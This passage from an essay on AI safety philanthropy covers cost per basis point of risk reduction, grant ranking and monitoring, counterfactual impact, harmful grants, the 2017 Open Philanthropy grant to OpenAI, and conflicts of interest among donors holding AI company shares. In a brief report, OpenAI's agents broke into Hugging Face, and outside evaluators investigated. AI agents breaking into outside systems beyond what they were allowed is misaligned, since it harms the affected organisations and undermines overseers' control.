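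The same method can also apply to political work. Zvi and Chen quote a Coefficient Giving calculation about the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports to American vessels. At 1,000 units per dollar, it would be worth spending $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the act ten years early. This implies that early repeal is worth 170 billion units. Economists can use shipping data to debate that figure, but they have no comparable data on the value of a new theory of AI alignment.

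### Risk reduction per dollar

The closest equivalent for existential risk is the cost of reducing it by one basis point, which is 0.01 percentage points. Sempere estimates this for technical AI safety research by treating the whole AI safety community as one project. The inputs are ranges:

- 300 to 10,000 people;
- $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year;
- careers of three to seven years so far;
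- a total reduction in existential risk of between 0.01 and 2 percentage points.

Using round numbers inside those ranges, we can estimate that employing two thousand people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1 billion. If they have reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points, each basis point cost $50 million.

A hypothetical campaign for a law on safety testing costs $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of passing a law that would otherwise fail. The law would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. The expected reduction is therefore half a basis point, at $20 million per basis point, so the campaign looks two and a half times as cost-effective as the research.

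| Assumed effect of the safety community so far | Research, $ million per basis point | Campaign, $ million per basis point | Better grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 points | 500 | 20 | Campaign |
| 0.2 points | 50 | 20 | Campaign |
| 2 points | 5 | 20 | Research |

Raising one input tenfold makes the research four times as good as the campaign. All three values are within Sempere's range, and no existing data could show which is right. When all the inputs vary at once, Sempere's estimate ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The calculation also gives the average cost of past work, but a donor needs to know how much the next researcher will add.

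Such estimates are better at ruling out extremes. Sempere proposes funding anything that reduces existential risk by a basis point for less than about $5.4 million and rejecting anything that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. The lower threshold is based on a scenario in which donors spend everything they have to remove all existential risk. With $8 billion and a 15 percent risk, they could pay about $5.3 million for each of 1,500 basis points. The upper threshold is based on the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, with tens of millions of people working for decades.

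Sempere did this work some years before publishing it, and the lower threshold is now out of date. With $60 billion, or 15 percent of the AI donors' money, the same calculation would give $40 million per basis point. The imaginary campaign would pass easily, and the research would narrowly fail in the middle row of the table.

Other people's bars differ even more, partly because people set them to answer different questions. Sempere lists answers from $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, once used a figure equivalent to $20 billion. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* gives the same figure, alongside one respondent's bar of $1 billion. Open Philanthropy used its figure to compare existential risk with global health, not to set the price that a donor choosing among AI safety grants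 should be willing to pay. Sempere gives the example of headphones, which may be worth $6,000 to their owner, though nobody should pay that much when a shop sells them for $500.

### Ranking grants against one another

Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the value per dollar of its grants on existential risk but didn't trust the results enough to act on them. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area. By early 2023, it had used a different method to set a bar for new grants.

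The funder's staff ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would choose if they could make only one. They ranked parts of some grants separately, because an organisation's first $1 million may do much more good than its next. They then sorted the list into tiers and set a new bar for funding, based on how much the funder could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years. About 40 percent of its past grantmaking, by value, was clearly above this bar. Another 30 percent would qualify under certain conditions, for instance if the grant took little time to investigate.

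A new applicant therefore competes with the weakest grant the funder would still make. This is a sensible way to spend a fixed budget, and it needs no absolute measure of risk. But it can't show whether that weakest grant does any good. If staff overrate policy papers, they may rank them all correctly and still fund too many. Outsiders can't easily check the cutoff either, because it depends on a ranking of particular grants that the funder hasn't published.

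Any ranking like this depends on expert judgement. Asking several experts helps if they form their views independently, but experts in a small field often share teachers, employers and assumptions. The S-process combines their judgements without testing them against results. Checklists look more objective, but, as Sempere points out, a project that scores twice as many points isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

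A small donor who uses another fund's choices as a benchmark depends on how carefully that fund evaluates grants and on whether it keeps operating. Sempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund this way but decided against it, partly because its managers spent only about an hour on each grant. The fund is now closing.

### Papers, laws and careers

Donors can also count a grant's intermediate results, which appear within months or years. A donor who agrees on these results with the grantee in advance can at least see whether the work happened.

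The most common mistake is to measure a charity's outputs, meaning what it produces, when donors need to know about outcomes, meaning what changes as a result. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, describes a charity that reported making 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that only 20 percent had been even partially carried out. The same article cites a survey by the think tank Future Matters in which 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Those 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

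Lewars recommends agreeing on a handful of targets before sending the money, and having the grantee put a probability on each. A climate advocacy group did this in 2025. Five of its targets were:

| Target | Group's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Protect funding for a federal energy loan programme | 25 percent |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power | 60 percent |
| Pass a bill on measuring industrial emissions in the House | 20 percent |
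| Pass the same bill in the Senate | 30 percent |
| Pass a bipartisan bill on permits | 65 percent |

The probabilities add up to 2, so a well-calibrated group should expect to hit two of the five targets. If it hits all five, it probably set its estimates too low. If it misses all five, it may have been overconfident, but a well-calibrated group would also miss all five about 6 percent of the time if the targets were independent.

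A monitoring plan takes little work and improves on what most donors do now. Lewars, whose advisory firm sells help with such plans, says a grantee needs only about half a day for one. But a plan doesn't show that the group caused any of the results. An advocacy group could score perfectly by choosing bills that would have passed anyway. For better evidence, a donor can check the text of a law, which sometimes copies a group's wording, or ask congressional staff which groups influenced them. A law the group did bring about may still be a bad one. Reasonable people disagree about whether slowing down AI would help, and a monitoring plan can't settle that.

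FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* comes closer to answering the donor's question by forecasting the chance of success at different levels of funding. If a $400,000 gift raises the chance from 20 to 25 percent, its effect is the 5-point increase, not the full 25 percent. But many of the forecasts define success as two official citations or documented uses of new work by the end of 2028. FutureSearch notes that many organisations already privately use research tools from a group called Transluce, but seldom name such tools in public. A measure like this gives Transluce little credit for that private use and favours groups that are good at getting cited.

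Papers have a similar weakness, because citations measure how much attention a paper got, which may have little to do with safety. Careers are even harder to interpret. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. Another organisation told a donor that somebody it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before the organisation said this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

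As more money arrives, grantees have more reason to pursue whatever donors measure. *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* warns that researchers will relabel other work as safety research to attract funding. The number of safety papers could then rise quickly without any increase in safety.

### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. For a training programme, a donor has to ask whether the graduate would have found a job in AI safety anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If either is true, the programme has added little, though it may have saved the graduate or the employer some time.

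A donor's impact also depends on what other funders would do. Suppose a project would do 10 units of good and there is a 70 percent chance that another funder would pay for it. If the donor pays instead, that funder can spend its money on its next-best project, worth 6 units. The donor's expected impact is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6, or 7.2 units. Displacing another funder therefore wastes less than it first seems to, provided that the funder has good projects left and pays for them.

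Counting this way can also assign too much credit. If a project worth 10 units would fail without either of its two funders, each can truthfully claim an impact of 10, for a total of 20. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined, so each funder here gets 5. Nobody can calculate Shapley values for a real field, but Sempere suggests roughly approximating them by marking down a grant's impact according to how many other people were needed.

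### Looking back at past grants

Very few people have published retrospective evaluations of AI safety grants. Most of these evaluations cover training programmes, and they are weak.

MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, is one of the more open programmes. It surveyed its alumni and 46 percent replied. Of those, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. If everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed, the 78 percent would fall to about 36 percent of all alumni. Thirty percent of alumni also said they would have taken part without pay, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

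By mid-2026, none of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, had published a comparison of their participants with rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. AI Safety Camp, one of the least well funded, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that participants were already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field without the camp.

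A better study would be fairly cheap. Each programme could use old application scores and public career records to compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar, because the scores are noisy. When a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and reassessed them some time later, many of the ratings changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Cohorts are small (12 to 16 people at LASR Labs and around 30 at ARENA), so several programmes would need to pool their data.

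Staff at one programme object that a study of borderline cases would miss the programme's top three participants, who often matter more than the other twelve combined. That is true, but the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. MATS doubts that randomly admitting applicants would justify the delay and wasted mentor time if very capable AI is only a few years away. Comparing past applicants would avoid both problems.

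Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, claims that grantmakers like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. There are plausible examples, such as Apollo Research, whose head has said that it wouldn't exist without MATS. But Hazell was a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, and outsiders can't check the claim because Coefficient Giving hasn't published its detailed investigation of MATS's impact.

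Even in global health, GiveWell only began systematic retrospective evaluations in 2025, according to Lewars, and found that some grants had done much better than its models predicted and some worse. Estimates for AI grants are probably further off, because their results are harder to measure than those of health programmes.

Small organisations can learn from their own records without a formal study. Balsa Research, Zvi's policy group, gave two academic teams about $60,000 to study the Jones Act. Zvi and Chen report that neither team has produced meaningful results so far, and that Balsa has moved more of its research in-house. This admission is useful to donors because it includes the sum and what Balsa changed.

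### Paying for past results

A funder can avoid predicting success by paying only after the work is done. In 2024, for example, Alex Lintz asked donors on Manifund for money, mostly to pay for earlier work on how to communicate about AI safety. Donors can then read the finished work instead of a proposal.

The payments have to be large to encourage new projects. If a project costs $100,000 and has a 10 percent chance of success, its backers need to expect $1 million for a success just to break even. People without savings would need investors to fund their work until the payment arrives. The donor still has to decide what counts as success, but can do so later, when there is more evidence.

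It can reward recklessness too. Suppose the same project also had a 10 percent chance of doing serious damage. The backers collect $1 million if it goes well and lose only their $100,000 if it goes badly. To avoid encouraging such bets, the funder would have to pay what the project was worth at the start, counting the possible damage even if it never happened.

### Accepting many failures

Coefficient Giving treats a 10 percent chance of 30,000 units per dollar as equal to a near-certain 3,000 units per dollar. It calls this hits-based giving. In *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund compares its method to that of a venture capital firm that invests in many startups and hopes to profit from a few.

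Lewars argued in 2026 that many donors take too much risk with their investments and too little with their grants. They keep the money they plan to give in shares of a single AI company, then give it only to charities with the strongest evidence, partly because a failed grant is more embarrassing than a failed investment. Lewars recommended that donors diversify their wealth and, as a starting point, put 70 percent of their giving into well-evidenced charities, 20 to 30 percent into funds that take risks, and up to 10 percent directly into very speculative projects.

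Donors who want big successes also need to make enough grants. About 4 percent of venture investments return more than ten times the money. At that rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82 percent chance of having no big success. With 50 grants, the chance falls to 13 percent. This is a good reason for busy donors to use a pooled fund, though Lewars manages one and so has an interest in the advice.

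One reader asked why a donor should keep a cautious core instead of giving everything to whatever has the highest expected value. The objection has some force, because the benefits depend on everyone's grants together, and one donor's five failures matter little if other donors are backing 500 other projects. A cautious core mainly protects the donor from getting discouraged and giving up. Lewars thought the reader's position was defensible but didn't want to recommend it to donors in general. The argument for a cautious core also applies less to AI safety than to global health, since almost no AI safety grant has strong evidence behind it.

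Tolerance of failure makes poor judgement hard to detect. A funder whose true success rate is 10 percent will see no successes in 20 grants about 12 percent of the time. If the true rate is 4 percent, the chance rises to 44 percent. Twenty failures are therefore fairly weak evidence of how good the funder is. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as a mistake, such as backing a dishonest founder or a plan with an obvious flaw, and to count mistakes separately from reasonable bets that lost.

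### Grants that do harm

The comparison with venture capital fails when a grant can make things worse, because a charity can do damage worth far more than its budget, while an investor can lose no more than the stake.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on human ratings made them better at following instructions but also much more useful as products, and researchers still disagree about whether it was good for safety on balance. Sempere raises the same doubt about the whole AI safety community. Some of its members helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its warnings may have shown less scrupulous people how powerful AI could become.

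In the earlier example, $1 billion of research reduced the risk by 20 basis points. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it instead raised the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20, or 8 basis points, and the cost per basis point rises from $50 million to $125 million. If the chance of harm reaches 50 percent, the expected benefit is zero, and no amount of spending is justified. A donor can favor research with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which Sempere suggests. One can also argue that AI now attracts so much attention that safety groups can't add much to it, but this doesn't address the harm from research that improves the models.

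Advocacy can backfire by making true warnings easier to dismiss. A critic of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, objected that its website had overstated the chance that AI would let hackers shut down the internet. The critic feared that people who knew about computer security would then ignore the group's other claims. PauseAI changed the text after a conversation. A donor who had reviewed dozens of organisations still ranked PauseAI's American branch among the best, and thought it more competent than most possible protest groups. Neither the critic nor the donor had a measurement of the campaign's effect on public opinion.

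Independent funders can also make a harmful grant more likely. Suppose ten funders each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. A committee of the ten would almost certainly reject it. But if any of them can fund it alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of donors grows.

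A funder who is about to support a project alone should ask why other funders declined. If several of them independently thought the project dangerous, the lone supporter is probably mistaken. One funder's enthusiasm is enough reason to fund a project that at worst will waste money, but a project that could do lasting damage needs wider agreement, which a rushed donor is less likely to seek.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

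In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical essay from 2017, calculated that the grant exceeded all Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

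*OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why Open Philanthropy made the grant. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and much less from what OpenAI did with the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. Close involvement might lead to more safety research at OpenAI and make such research more respectable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was also willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

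The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, and few people would have made it in 2017, but that doesn't show that the grant made things better. The critical essay argued that OpenAI hardly needed the money and was really getting an endorsement. In 2023, a commenter on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* thought the influence had been cheap and had increased OpenAI's emphasis on alignment. They saw the endorsement as the main possible harm, because it may have encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI, but guessed that their presence was good on balance.

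Karnofsky discussed the criticism in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but added that OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents.

How much the grant sped up OpenAI depends on what would have happened without it. OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, and the $30 million grant equalled 3 percent of that. One defender, who had gone over the history with Karnofsky, saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, but thought it would have run short of money earlier, and so raised its next round and set up its for-profit arm sooner. On that view, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down. A critic replied that more money pays for more experiments, each of which could produce a breakthrough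 that attracts investors. Both accounts are plausible, and they differ on the direction of the effect as well as its size.

The board seat did not secure lasting influence. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The case for the grant rested on influence over OpenAI, so the loss of that influence counts heavily against the grant, though directors may have achieved useful things in the previous six years.

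The people best placed to judge the grant also had close ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Daniela Amodei. Its plan for learning from the grant was better than most. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally every year and more thoroughly after three, asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leader in AI, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. It did not say in advance how likely it thought each answer was, and it does not appear to have published the three-year review.

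## Donors whose wealth comes from the AI companies

Founders and employees of AI companies may become the main funders of the groups that test those companies' models, criticise their conduct and campaign for laws to restrain them. Thousands of these people own shares in the companies, so the conflict of interest involves far more people than the one in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which involved a few people who shared a house.

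The Anthropic founders' shares are worth about $140 billion at the listing price. If an outside evaluator found a flaw that delayed a new model and lowered the share price by 1 percent, the founders would lose $1.4 billion on paper. That is nearly 40 times Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. An employee with $9 million of shares would lose $90,000. A promise to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a donor who plans to spend all the money on malaria nets still wants the shares to be worth more.

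Beliefs and friendships may bias these donors more than money does. Many people who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI think the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading companies, and they work alongside colleagues who agree. An employee who sold every share would still have the same beliefs and friends.

### How money could bend judgement

The crudest way for a donor to favor an AI company is to refuse a grant to its critics. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving could have had other reasons. It may think that campaigns for a pause won't work or will backfire, and Moskovitz has said that political fights take energy he doesn't have. An outsider can't tell from a single refusal which motive was behind it. A comparison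 of how often Coefficient Giving rejects critics of Anthropic and equally capable critics of OpenAI would help, but nobody seems to have published one.

Self-censorship is even harder to detect. A director who hopes for gifts from Anthropic employees may cut a harsh paragraph from a report without anyone else knowing. The best evidence is about the companies' own staff. The safety group Palisade Research released interviews with current and former AI company employees about existential risk. According to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing the subject, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Charities aren't bound by an employer's rules, but many have less money to fall back on than these employees do.

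Friendship can have the same effect even when no one is thinking about money, because it is unpleasant to publish a damning report about people one sees socially.

The choice of which topics to fund is probably the most powerful of these mechanisms, and the easiest to defend. If 100 donors each support the research they find most promising, none of them has suppressed anything, but the field may end up with plenty of interpretability research and very few campaigners. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for approaches that get companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". That makes sense if nobody can slow the companies down anyway, but it would also appeal to their shareholders.

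### Ties between Anthropic, funders and evaluators

Karnofsky is the best-known link between Open Philanthropy, which he used to run, and Anthropic, whose president is his wife. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired him. He later led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models.

The revised policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and says these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has raised the difficulty that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit could probably satisfy the policy while depending on donors with large Anthropic shareholdings, because it would own no shares itself.

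The field's earlier donors also have ties to Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried was an early investor, as were Moskovitz and Tallinn, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. The three were the field's largest donors in 2022. In 2025 Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors to the company's board.

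Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But those who registered are a small minority of Anthropic's thousands of employees.

The table shows the documented money behind three research groups and one news outlet that covers the industry.

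| Organisation | Known funding | Link to AI wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 | Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake |
| Epoch AI | About $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 | The same |
| METR | Foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute, Longview's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Tallinn, SFF's main donor, invested in Anthropic; AI companies supply free use of their models |
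| Transformer | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake |

Redwood is the clearest case of dependence. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes it as a group that Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, since nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in its first year. Still, Redwood was drawing on its savings, and one funder then gave it more than 12 times its 2024 spending.

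Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received $22.7 million of its 2026 funding in a single general grant in October, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, to the organisations that ran and funded them. The companies ran 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. A small set of outside organisations ran the remaining 166 or so. Some of these organisations are funded by developers they help to evaluate, and the funding behind the group is more concentrated than chance would produce. The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. In most published testing, a company is judging its own product, which is a more direct conflict of interest than any a donor could cause. Donors who pay for outside tests can reduce that problem even if they own shares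 in AI companies, provided they do not interfere with the evaluators' work.

### The difference between a tie and influence

A financial tie shows that somebody had a motive or an opportunity to influence a decision, but proving influence requires showing that the decision would have been different without the tie. There seems to be no public case of a donor with AI shares getting an evaluator to change its findings. That is mildly reassuring, but the most likely forms of influence, such as a dropped paragraph or a project that nobody proposed, would leave no trace.

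After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, to investigate. They published a critical report, but Redwood's main funder has a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so harsh findings about OpenAI would not hurt that funder and might help it. Their willingness to publish is therefore weak evidence of what a group in Redwood's position would do if it found something equally bad at Anthropic.

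In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The review comes closer to testing how a group that accepts money from AI company employees would behave, but it can't show this because METR now refuses such money.

There is a little evidence that grantees can criticise their funder. Transformer published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its primary funder, and disclosed the relationship in the same article. Asterisk, which Coefficient Giving also supports, gave Rob Reich a lot of space to question the power of large donors, though he also advised the audience to donate to Coefficient Giving. Both outlets were publishing someone else's criticism, which is easier than making a damaging finding of their own.

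A better test would take years. If shareholders' money shapes the field, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than equally competent groups that don't. Someone would have to judge the groups' competence without knowing which had been funded, ideally starting before the employees' lock-up ends.

### Attempts to limit the conflict

In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit that was to reinvest the returns, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). Anthropic's growth since then could explain most of the gap between that figure and Bass's unconfirmed $7.7 billion.

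The move helps by removing the couple's personal incentive, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would still mean fewer grants. Selling the shares would remove the conflict almost entirely, though it would also mean giving up any further growth, which could be worth billions to other charities.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024. He had said the organization would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, because he was married to the president of an AI company. His wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carry important voting rights.

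Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy. Telling the other people who approve the grant may be enough for a mild conflict, but for a more serious one, an independent reviewer looks at the grant or the investigator withdraws. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. Coefficient Giving also generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards, so a seat like Karnofsky's at OpenAI would now need a special justification.

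These are sensible rules, but outsiders can't see the lists or find out how often anyone withdraws. The public summary covers only staff, so an employee could follow every rule and still recommend grants from a fortune that is partly in Anthropic shares.

METR has the strictest policy on donations from AI company employees. It accepts none made by them or at their direction, and it has never taken money from the companies themselves. Its founder, Barnes, once described a looser policy, under which METR accepted donations from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided the total stayed below half of its funding.

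Even this rule doesn't cover investors such as Tallinn, and it may not cover an employee who pays into a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. METR also uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. A company that disliked a finding could withdraw that access, which might hurt METR's research more than losing a donor would.

Other proposals try to separate the money from the findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a separately governed administrator that would collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones. The administrator would never see the findings, because knowing them might threaten its impartiality. Donors could use the same arrangement, so that an Anthropic employee, for example, could pay into a common fund without choosing the evaluator or learning the results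 before everyone else. But an administrator who can't read the findings can't judge the quality of the work, so somebody else has to. Donors can also stop paying into the fund if they dislike the published results.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions on access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments pay for evaluation and protect it by law from the companies being tested. That would deal with donors' conflicts of interest, but it would leave evaluators exposed to pressure from whichever government is in power, and the current US government is hostile to much of this work.

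### Research and advocacy

Critics expect AI company employees to fund technical research and leave political campaigns short of money. According to Transformer, little of this wealth is likely to go to PauseAI, Evitable or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which all criticize the race to build more powerful AI. The preference for research isn't necessarily selfish, since engineers find engineering easier to judge and many think research will do more good than a campaign for a pause.

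US law and Anthropic's matching programme both favour giving to charities over funding political work. Donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns, and private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying. A US charity may do some lobbying, but a group that wants to do much more usually needs another legal form, and gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. Anthropic matches only shares that employees pledge to charities.

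The table shows what donors could do with $1 million if everything they don't give to charity is taxed at 40 percent.

| Donor | To a charity, $ million | To a lobbying group, $ million | How much more good per dollar the lobbying must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider giving from salary | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 times |
| Later Anthropic employee, matched one to one | 2 | 0.6 | 3.3 times |
| Early Anthropic employee, matched three to one | 4 | 0.6 | 6.7 times |

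Employees who give shares to charity usually get an income tax deduction as well, which strengthens the case for charity. So an early employee who thought lobbying did five times as much good as research would still be right to pledge the matched shares to research. But the match covers at most half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later one's, and they can spend the rest on politics.

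Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company, a form that can give to politics as well as to charity. But Olson reports that Anthropic says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. Anthropic does put money into politics through its gift to Public First Action, a group it chose itself. It is unlikely to fund groups that want to stop it from building its next model.

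This strengthens the case for independent donors to fund advocacy. They give up less by forgoing the tax deduction, and opponents can't dismiss a campaign as a front for Anthropic if none of its money comes from there. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them. Not all of these opportunities are political, but a factor of two to five would exceed the 1.7 an outsider needs to make up for the lost deduction, though not the higher factor an early employee needs.

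The argument shows that advocacy is neglected, but not that any particular campaign is good. A donor who thinks a pause would give the lead to a less careful developer has no reason to fund a campaign for one just because nobody else will. But donors who favour strict limits and own no AI shares can probably do more good by funding advocacy than technical research.

### The case for taking the money

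People who build AI know a lot about how it might go wrong. They can often tell whether a research proposal makes sense, and some have spent years thinking about risks that most foundations ignored until recently. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI safety "have aged really well". The Hugging Face investigation supports his claim, because when OpenAI needed outside experts, donors had already paid to build up a group that could help.

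Berger also thinks that infrastructure like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have set up AI safety institutes, but he says they have struggled to keep staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators and names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. An evaluator funded by a conflicted donor is usually better than no evaluator at all.

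METR's list of supporters suggests that there are alternative donors, at least for a famous group. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED) and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient Giving. A new evaluator without METR's reputation would probably find it much harder to attract such supporters.

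Having several funders also reduces the influence of each. An evaluator with five equal funders can offend one and still keep 80 percent of its income. But if four of the five own Anthropic shares, it has much less protection when it publishes a critical finding about Anthropic.

The conflict of interest also depends on what the money is for. An Anthropic employee who funds germ-killing lamps, or basic research that doesn't involve judging companies, creates no conflict worth worrying about, but one who funds the group that decides whether Anthropic's next model is safe creates a serious one. Donors could therefore divide the work so that AI company staff fund most of the research and other donors fund evaluators and critics first. This would require no new law, but independent donors would have to give much more than they do now.

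### The political attacks of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration and its allies attacked effective altruism and the groups it funds. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) describes a White House memo that called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

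Much of this is name-calling, but some of it can be checked. The White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Coefficient Giving does fund shrimp welfare work, but it also set aside $1 billion in 2026 for GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly help poor families keep their children alive. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an adult's death is perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Amodei did write that, in a 2010 blog post about where to donate. Anyone choosing between health programmes has to make some comparison of this kind, and Amodei's has no bearing on who funds AI safety.

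The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case. It alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to slow AI down, and it traced links among the people who responded to the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the links are real. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to write the investigation, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is now at METR. Encode AI, which supported an open letter from AI company staff calling for a slower pace, has received money from SFF. Several other claims are misleading or wrong:

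- The article says two members of Congress who introduced AI bills took donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a political action committee.
- It connects Page Hedley, a leader of another group behind the letter, to Bankman-Fried because Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, well after the Future Fund closed.
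- It says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded it, but other people run it.
- It presents METR and Redwood's investigation as a step in the campaign without mentioning that OpenAI had brought them in.

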